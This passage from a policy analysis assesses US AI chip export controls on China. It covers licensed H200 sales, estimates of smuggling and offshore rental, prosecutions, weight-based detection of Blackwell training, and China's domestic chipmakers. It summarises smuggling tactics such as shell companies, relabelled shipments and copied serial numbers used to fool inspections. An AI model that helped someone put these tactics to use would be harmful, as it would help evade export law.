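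These figures are consistent because they describe different stages of a sale. A US licence permits a shipment, but the Chinese buyer may also need Beijing's approval, and the exporter must meet the licence's conditions. Those conditions were still holding up H200 shipments in February 2026, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The House Select Committee cites reports that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese companies. But Beijing also in effect blocked imports to protect its own chipmakers, so neither government's approval guaranteed delivery.

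Nvidia's $2.4 billion in revenue is the best evidence of how many chips arrived, since companies normally record a sale when they deliver the goods. If that revenue had come from 900,000 chips, each would have cost less than $2,700, far too little for an H200. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would have paid for about 96,000 chips.

| Stage | Chips | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US government approves licences (Nvidia and AMD) | nearly 900,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
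| Beijing reportedly approves purchases | more than 400,000 | after January 2026 |
| Nvidia makes sales, at an assumed $25,000 a chip | about 96,000 | quarter to 25 October 2026 |

If the officials were right in July, nearly all of Nvidia's deliveries under the new policy came in that one quarter, and the company stopped shipping three weeks after the quarter ended. The number of chips could be higher if some were H20s, which are cheaper, or lower if the revenue included whole servers. AMD's deliveries would add to the total. Still, licensed sales in 2026 probably supplied China with about a tenth of the compute that Washington had approved. Critics who count all 900,000 chips as Chinese compute are counting chips licensed rather than chips delivered, though most might have been delivered if Beijing had wanted them.

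### How smugglers move chips

Smugglers have to hide the real buyer from the seller and the chips from customs. They usually set up a company in a country where the chips need no licence, buy servers in its name and send them on to China with false papers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes Chinese dealers who worked through foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

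Larger smuggling operations pass through a real data centre first. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* summarises one account, in which Nvidia or its partners installed and tested servers at sites in Southeast Asia. Dealers then allegedly took the servers apart, got them through customs under false descriptions and rebuilt them in China. They preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to move than the largest systems. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom" data centres.

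Inspections do not always stop chip smuggling. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told the House science committee in 2025 that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. He knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but his industry sources said it was under way by early 2024.

US enforcement has been thin. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing reportedly limited what it could investigate inside China. Chip companies also have little reason to look hard for smugglers, because an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. A lack of detailed evidence therefore does not prove that little smuggling took place.

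### Estimates of smuggling

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their probabilistic model started from known cases, allowed for doubts about each report and extrapolated to undiscovered cases. Their evidence included reports in six news outlets, one of them about a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s.

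The listings are weak evidence, as Grunewald and Fist acknowledge, because several dealers can advertise the same chips and a dealer can advertise chips he only hopes to obtain. Yet elsewhere in the paper they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a model whose range begins at 10,000. They estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10 per cent.

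In 2024, smuggled chips reportedly cost not much more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and arrived within weeks. If these reports are accurate, they undercut FDD's argument that the black market proves the controls are working, because Chinese buyers willing to deal with smugglers faced little extra cost or delay.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later and larger estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000, so the bottom of the range would mean that hardly any smuggling went undetected. The median would mean that a little over half went undetected.

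The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates are compatible. CNAS counted chips smuggled in a single year, whereas Epoch AI converted all chips smuggled through 2025 into H100-equivalents. By 2025 smugglers had moved on to Blackwell chips, each of which counts as more than one H100. If all the smuggled chips had been B200s, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only 290,000 chips.

Press reports have confused these units. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. Mahadik (2026) repeats the number in The Indian Express. Two million is above Epoch AI's published range but close to the total compute that its figures imply for China from every source, so a reporter may have mistaken the total for the smuggled part. Mahadik also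 cites semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that smugglers had moved over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, or up to 1.5 million processors. That would be at or above the top of Epoch AI's range, depending on the mix of chips.

Trade statistics offer a partial check on estimates of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs, while the importer in China may have less to hide. The gap could also have an innocent cause, such as the two customs services classifying the same goods differently. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the $120 million order, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 64,000 H100s. If smuggling explains the whole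 gap, it accounts for about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate, and the rest must have taken other routes or entered China under other descriptions.

Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls but does not cancel them. Epoch AI estimates that the documented 300,000 H100-equivalents equal roughly a quarter of the computing power China acquired legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents multiplies China's compute by 1.55. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula d = ln r / ln g, with r = 1.55 and g = 5, implies that smuggling saves Chinese developers about three months. The bottom of Epoch AI's range would save them about seven weeks and the top about six months.

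### Prosecutions

In the largest case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The three, including a co-founder, are accused of scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. According to Reuters, this included AI servers full of Nvidia chips. That sum would buy about 50,000 H100s at $50,000 each, or 8 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate, but it is an alleged figure and covers more than chips.

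Other cases are much smaller. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips through a front company, ALX Solutions. The House Select Committee reports that the company sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, and that the money came from firms in Hong Kong and China rather than from the supposed customers. Singapore police arrested nine people in February 2025, and prosecutors charged three of them. Grunewald and Fist value the servers in that case at $390 million.

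Since July 2025, Malaysia has required exporters to notify its government at least 30 days before they ship high-performance American AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Smugglers continued to use the country. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers with AI chips in a shipment declared as ordinary computer parts.

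### Offshore compute

Renting chips is simpler than smuggling them, because the chips stay in place and the Chinese developer's engineers control the training run over the internet. People can carry data that are too large or too sensitive to send. AFP's *Malaysia verifying report of Chinese firm bypassing US tech curbs* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home.

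Nobody has published a good estimate of how much offshore compute Chinese developers rent, but figures for Malaysia give a sense of the scale. Fernholz cites Epoch AI data showing that the country imported about 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to about 275,000 to 630,000 H100s depending on the mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips. The trade grew quickly. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) puts Malaysia's imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, at $2.74 billion in April 2025. These figures include chips for American and local customers, and any later smuggled to China.

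The data for Singapore are even poorer. Breached.company's *The Digital Silk Road in Suitcases* cites an estimate by the property firm Jones Lang LaSalle that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together have nearly 2,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity. This figure covers all kinds of computing, most of it unrelated to Chinese AI.

The House Select Committee cites reports that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani's hardware had previously been worth about $100 million. The new chips would provide as much computing power as about 82,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia and more than a hundred times the limit in the November 2026 rule. Alibaba also reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres.

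The United States can cut off Chinese customers' access to offshore compute, as BIS has begun to do, whereas chips already in China keep working. But a B200 rented in Malaysia trains models as fast as one in China. When large-scale rental needed no licence, the controls mostly affected where the biggest Chinese companies trained their models and how much they paid to do so.

### The Megaspeed investigation

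Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, may have supplied China with computing power both by renting out chips and by smuggling them. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. It puts the company's total imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. At $50,000 to $70,000 each, that is roughly 65,000 to 90,000 chips.

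According to Reuters, authorities have investigated for more than two years whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which would have been illegal. Renting out the chips from its own data centres would generally have been allowed. Ownership matters too, because the licence requirement covers companies headquartered in China. C4ADS found that Megaspeed had a tangled ownership structure and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

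In late November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist. The listing blocks future shipments but does not establish what happened to earlier ones. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Fernholz cites a Bloomberg report that a firm linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped smuggle chips to a data centre in Shanghai. Mahadik writes that US authorities also suspect her of spying for Beijing, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November after reports of a relationship with her. The smuggling and spying claims remain allegations.

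The Megaspeed case also shows that adding up the estimates for the different routes could count some chips twice. A chip that arrived legally in Malaysia and later went to Shanghai appears in Malaysia's import figures and may appear again in an estimate of smuggling.

### Hardware traces in published weights

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small non-profit called Unemployment Labs, published a way to tell, without trade data or informants, which chips a developer had used. He found that six models from four Chinese companies contain number patterns that match Blackwell chips, which those companies could not buy without a US licence. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) cites the version of his report revised on 12 November.

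The method relies on how software sets a model's weights before training, using numbers that look random but come from a fixed procedure. In PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models, a given starting number, or seed, always produces the same sequence. The chip divides the work among many threads that run in parallel, each filling positions at regular intervals. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example. With 48 threads, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 threads, it puts the same three numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81.

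The number of threads that share the work depends on the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper chips have 132 processing units, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell processors with an Nvidia central processor, have 152. Each unit runs 2,048 threads, so a Hopper chip divides the work among 270,336 threads and a B200 among 303,104. The same sequence therefore ends up in a different arrangement on a B200 than on a Hopper chip.

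Training then changes nearly all of the numbers, but some survive. For instance, training may not change the weights for symbols that never occur in the training data. Other weights keep a faint statistical resemblance to their first values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers, then tested the best candidates on weights he had left out of the search. With that many attempts, some combinations would match by chance, and he calculated that the best chance match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

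| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 |

DePue also repeated the procedure on real chips. He selected 469 rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a B300 reproduced 445 of them bit for bit. The Russian technology site iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) adds that another 16 rows matched closely and that training had partly changed the remaining 8. An H100 could not reproduce the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, but the B300 did not. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tested from Kimi K3.

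DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their training hardware, and according to Mahadik it was right every time. This suggests that developers do not often create a model's first weights on one chip and train it on another, because some of the 24 results should then have been wrong. Any particular model could still be an exception, and DePue writes only that the pattern "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training".

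The only alternative he identified is an AMD MI300X chip with about half of its 304 processing units switched off, which produced the same layouts when he tested it. But AMD and Nvidia chips round some calculations differently. Of the 377 surviving values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash on which the two makers' chips disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not rule out AMD in this way for the other five models, though a developer would have had little reason to disable half of every chip. The AMD chips also need a licence for China, so the hardware would be restricted in either case.

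Outside confirmation is still limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that DePue said unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results. As of 14 November, the public code did not include the data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are the most convincing because they combine exact matches on a physical Blackwell chip with evidence against the use of AMD chips.

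DePue's findings do not show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. They also do not describe six separate training runs, because Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by refining Kimi K3.

Other allegations supply some of the missing details, but they conflict with one another or rest on unnamed sources. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would suggest smuggling. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American hardware before releasing the model. If DeepSeek tried, it failed to remove them from the first version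 of the weights, which survives.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. Rental seems more likely than smuggling to explain at least some of the models that match the GB200 or GB300. Nvidia sells these chips mainly in large racks, which Jensen Huang has said weigh nearly two tons, whereas smugglers reportedly prefer eight-chip servers. But racks that heavy could still be smuggled by freight, and Blackwell chips have certainly reached China, since The Vanguard mentions B300s found exposed on China Telecom's network.

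Many Chinese developers did not use Blackwell. The latest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu (Z.AI), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. The method cannot distinguish between Hopper chips, so the chip could be an H800 that Nvidia sold legally in 2023, a licensed H200 or a smuggled H100. DePue found no usable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on another kind of specialised AI chip.

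DePue's estimates of how many chips the developers used are much less certain than his identification of the chips. He assumed that the hardware that created the first weights also trained the model, and he relied on guesses about training time, efficiency and the amount of data. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash he estimated 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells running for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500. The iXBT article gives 3,000 chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4,500 for Kimi K3 and about 12,000 for the five largest runs combined. The Vanguard notes that the authors are not confident in their counts.

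Even 12,000 would be only a third of the B200s that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia. One large offshore data centre could therefore have handled all five final training runs without smuggled chips, although the experiments beforehand would have needed much more compute. Unless DePue's estimates are far too high, each of these runs would now exceed the November 2026 rule's limit of about 333 B200s. To repeat one offshore, a developer would have to find a licensed site, split the work among many small sites or use chips the rule does not cover.

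## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Developers in China who cannot get enough foreign AI chips can buy Chinese ones, and critics argue that the controls have created a market for them. If the controls greatly speed up this import substitution (the replacement of imports with domestic goods), they may reduce China's compute for a few years but leave it with a chip industry that the United States can no longer restrict.

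The controls affect Chinese chipmakers in two opposite ways, which the debate often runs together. Restrictions on Nvidia's best chips give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought American. Restrictions on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory limit how many chips the same companies can make. A chipmaker's sales are the smaller of what customers want and what it can produce:

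sales = min(demand, capacity)

Keeping Nvidia out of China raises a Chinese chipmaker's sales if the chipmaker has idle capacity. If it already sells everything it can make, the main effect is higher prices, and its output grows only if it invests the extra profit in new capacity and can get the tools and memory it needs.

### Why critics think the controls backfire

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in May 2025 by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that cutting Chinese companies off from American suppliers gives them a stronger reason to replace those suppliers and a larger market to sell to. It adds that American chipmakers lose revenue that would have paid for their next generation of chips.

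The loss of revenue looks less serious for Nvidia than it did then. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the company's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion, or 2 per cent, of that.

ITIF's main example of faster substitution is Huawei. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerator in Taiwan in 2019. After US restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better chip, the 910B. But CFR reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the silicon pieces that hold the processor, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. That would have been enough for every accelerator Huawei shipped in 2025, even at two dies each, so Huawei's sales are a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make.

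CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to buy Chinese chips, since Washington could cut off an American supplier at any time. Beijing had urged them to buy Chinese chips for decades, but they mostly resisted because foreign chips were better. Their switch gave Chinese chipmakers customers whose orders and plans they could build around.

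The clearest evidence in CSIS's article is the rising share of the home market held by Chinese makers of chipmaking tools. They had 10 to 15 per cent before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. In tools for etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip, their share had reached 40 per cent. CSIS thinks these gains probably came mostly from tools for older kinds of chip.

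ITIF opposes the controls on chips but supports those on the most advanced chipmaking tools, arguing that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". But if denying China chips speeds up its chipmaking, denying it tools should speed up its toolmaking, and judging by the same figures, it seems to have done so. ITIF's position makes sense only if tools take much longer to replace than chips.

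The controls probably speed up China's own chip industry, at least in lithography, the step that prints circuits on silicon. 田's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* reports that a Huawei-backed start-up has built a prototype lithography machine that uses deep ultraviolet light, an older technology than ASML's best. Analysts expect it to take several more years to match ASML in mass production. CSIS mentions a reported Chinese prototype that uses extreme ultraviolet light, which the finest circuits require. Former ASML engineers reportedly built it partly with components from old ASML machines, so China is still far from having a domestic supply of such machines.

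### What the market shares measure

Most of the market shares in this debate come from the research firm IDC, whose reports Reuters obtained and other outlets repeated. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* gives IDC's totals for 2025, and The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives its breakdown by supplier. Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. The numbers marked with an asterisk in the table are calculated from IDC's rounded shares.

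| Supplier | Chips shipped in China, 2025 | Share | Chips shipped, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | about 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | 140,000* | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 100,000* | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | 80,000* | 4% |
| All suppliers | about 4 million | 100% | 2.008 million | 100% |

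Chinese companies together had 41 per cent of the market in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the four in the table and a fifth, Hygon, had 47 per cent. Smaller Chinese companies and foreign ones such as AMD shared another 19 per cent, so the total Chinese share was between 47 and 66 per cent. CSIS cites a projection by another research firm, TrendForce, of 50 per cent for the whole year.

Critics often contrast these figures with the 95 per cent market share that Nvidia once had. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* attributes that number to Nvidia itself, so the size of the fall since 2022 is uncertain. The estimate of the fall during 2026 is more reliable because IDC measured both the starting and ending figures. Nvidia's shipments in the first half were 44 per cent lower than a year earlier.

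The growth in Chinese chip shipments mostly replaced lost Nvidia shipments. IDC's growth rates imply that all suppliers shipped about 1.9 million chips in the first half of 2025. Over the following year, Nvidia's half-yearly shipments fell by about 530,000 and other suppliers' rose by about 640,000, so the total grew by 5 or 6 per cent.

IDC counts chips, however, not computing power. It did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. The 678,000 Nvidia chips would have matched the computing power of about 100,000 H100s if all were H20s, or about 1.6 million if all were B200s. CFR cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100. At that rate, Huawei's 572,000 chips matched about 340,000 H100s, which could be more than three times Nvidia's contribution or less than a quarter of it.

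Other figures are hard to reconcile with IDC's. Huawei executives say that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, according to 田, but by IDC's count it had not by June. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* cites Jensen Huang's claim that Nvidia's share had dropped to effectively nothing, though he may have left out weaker cards and smuggled chips. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136 per cent. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure, so DIGITIMES must be using a narrower definition.

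Market shares also do not show what buyers use the chips for. Leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips and run more of their finished models on Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

One exception is a model released by Zhipu that was trained on Chinese chips (Bresnick, 2026, *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*). But Zhipu has evidently not switched altogether, because the latest of its models that DePue examined matched Nvidia's Hopper chips.

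### Why Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand

Defenders of the controls, such as FDD, reply that Beijing's drive for its own chip industry began before the controls. Critics accept this. CSIS estimates that the government has put $150 billion into the effort, aiming to supply 70 per cent of China's chips of all kinds domestically by the end of 2025. Domestic chips had reached only about 30 per cent. The two sides therefore disagree about how much the controls added to a programme that was already large and behind schedule.

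Defenders also argue that Chinese output is small. CFR compared the total computing power of the chips that Huawei and Nvidia would make each year, in two cases for Huawei's production. The median case follows the highest public estimates for 2025 and assumes growth after that. The high case doubles the median case's numbers.

| Year | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chips, median case | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | Huawei's chips, high case | Share of Nvidia's |
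|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 | about 2.5% | 800,000 | about 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | about 2% | 2 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | about 1% | 4 million | about 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its production grows fivefold, because Nvidia makes more chips and much better ones. The new Ascend 950 chips in Huawei's plans for 2026 have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the older 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) suspects that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, struggles to produce the more powerful design in quantity.

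IDC's later count of 812,000 Huawei chips in 2025 matches the high case, which CFR had called very aggressive, although IDC may have included models weaker than the 910C. For 2026, the median case looks closer, since Huawei would ship about 1.1 million chips if it kept up its first-half pace.

CFR's forecast for 2027 now needs adjusting too. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter. Huawei says each generation roughly doubles the computing power of the last. If every chip it made in 2027 were a 960, the total computing power of its chips would therefore rise to only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's in the median case, or 4 per cent in the high case.

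But Nvidia sells to the whole world, and China only needs to replace the chips it would have bought, so CFR's estimate for the H200 is a better guide. Three million H200s would be about 9 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026, and more than twice what Huawei would make even in the high case. Split among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would let each company build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest in operation when CFR wrote. Huawei's output was therefore far too small to replace unrestricted American sales.

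Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. One Huawei system uses 384 accelerators to compete with an Nvidia system that uses 72. Its SuperPod technology will soon connect as many as 100,000 chips, and Huawei told customers in September that it had shipped more than 1,000 smaller linked systems, according to The Indian Express's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. Linking helps with large training runs, but it doesn't relieve a shortage of chips.

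A lack of advanced chipmaking tools is one cause of the shortage. CFR argues that without the best lithography machines, SMIC cannot get much beyond the 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. SMIC can make somewhat finer chips with older machines, but the method is slower and more wasteful. Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and that the share of chips that work is only a third of TSMC's.

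A shortage of memory is the other main cause. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reported in September 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying high-bandwidth memory on the grey market, often at several times the price outside China. Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon and two smaller companies had also raised their prices. Huawei says it designs the memory for its newest chips itself, but it has not said where or how it is made.

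Capacity was therefore the limiting factor in the formula above in 2026. 田 reports that Eric Xu, another of Huawei's chairmen, said demand in China far exceeded supply and Huawei could send only very small test quantities abroad. More orders would not have given Huawei more chips to sell. ITIF's mechanism was probably stronger earlier, when Chinese chipmakers still had trouble finding customers.

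Higher prices could still help Chinese chipmakers grow, but less than the increases suggest, because much of the extra money goes to memory dealers. Memory is a large part of the cost of an accelerator. Customers may provide a longer-lasting benefit by finding faults in the chips and writing software for them. Huawei said in September that its AI chips had 5,270 monthly active developers, a small number for a company that hopes to replace Nvidia.

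### What Beijing did when it could buy American chips

When Washington allowed sales of American chips, Chinese companies tried to return to them, but the Chinese government held them back. This suggests that the controls were not the main cause of China's shift to domestic chips.

Beijing refused imports of the H20 in 2025. After Washington approved the H200, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS. It also told data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers and chip factories to buy half of their tools domestically, Bresnick reports.

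The shortage then forced Chinese officials to back down in part. In July 2026 they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that the total might be less than 200,000. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

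ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Two people told Reuters that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's import approval. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, about six times Nvidia's licensed sales in the latest quarter. So either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the two sources overestimated the stockpile.

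Lack of interest from Chinese companies does not explain the delay. By late October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year before. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including the rest of the server, or about three times the price of Huawei's 950DT card. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* reports that Chinese companies had earlier shown little interest in Nvidia's cut-down chips, which they considered expensive for their performance.

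Chinese companies also rushed to order a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX PRO 5500, which needs no special permission from Washington. They ordered more than 6 million, although Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. They wanted the cards mainly for inference, the task for which Beijing was promoting Chinese chips.

CFR thought in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. This now looks less likely, since Beijing later restricted the H200 too. Beijing may have been waiting for Blackwell chips, but its rules for data centres and chip factories suggest a lasting industrial policy.

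Beijing's behaviour suggests that relaxing the controls now would not end import substitution. That conclusion assumes that China would treat a better offer as it treated the offer of the H200, which was two generations old, came with many conditions and depended on a licence that Washington could withdraw. A permanent offer of the latest chips might have been harder to refuse. But Bresnick doubts that any relaxation would change Beijing's plans, because China knows that the United States could cut it off again.

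If he is right, the 2022 controls may have lastingly reduced China's willingness to depend on American chips, as CSIS argues. Beijing might have been less strict with its companies if Washington had never shown that it would block sales. Beijing's actions in 2025 and 2026 are therefore good evidence of the effect of relaxing the controls, but poor evidence of what would have happened if they had never been imposed.

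The conclusion also assumes that Beijing can keep its companies away from chips they badly want. Beijing partly relented in July, when compute was short, and could relent further if Chinese models fall further behind. Large H200 imports would then compete directly with Huawei's chips, but Huawei would lose sales only if the imports were large enough to end the shortage.

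## How Chinese developers have adapted and how far behind they are

Chinese AI developers have had fewer and weaker accelerators than their American rivals because neither imports nor Huawei's output met their demand. They have designed models that need less compute, rented chips abroad, tried to train on Chinese chips, released smaller models, rationed access to their services and published model weights so that others could run the models. A developer with plenty of chips might also do several of these things, so each case needs evidence that the controls were the reason.

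### How DeepSeek built V3 on weakened chips

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng in 2015 that uses AI to trade. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that by mid-2022, before the first controls, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the best available. Only four other Chinese companies had as many. High-frequency traders compete to react a few nanoseconds sooner, so High-Flyer's engineers were already used to getting the most out of their hardware.

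Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023. It released its V2 model in May 2024, V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason at length, on 20 January 2025. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day.

V2 and V3 save compute mainly through a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its weights to process every token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. DeepSeek divided most of the weights into groups called experts and trained a small part of the model to pick a few experts for each token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use:

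training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

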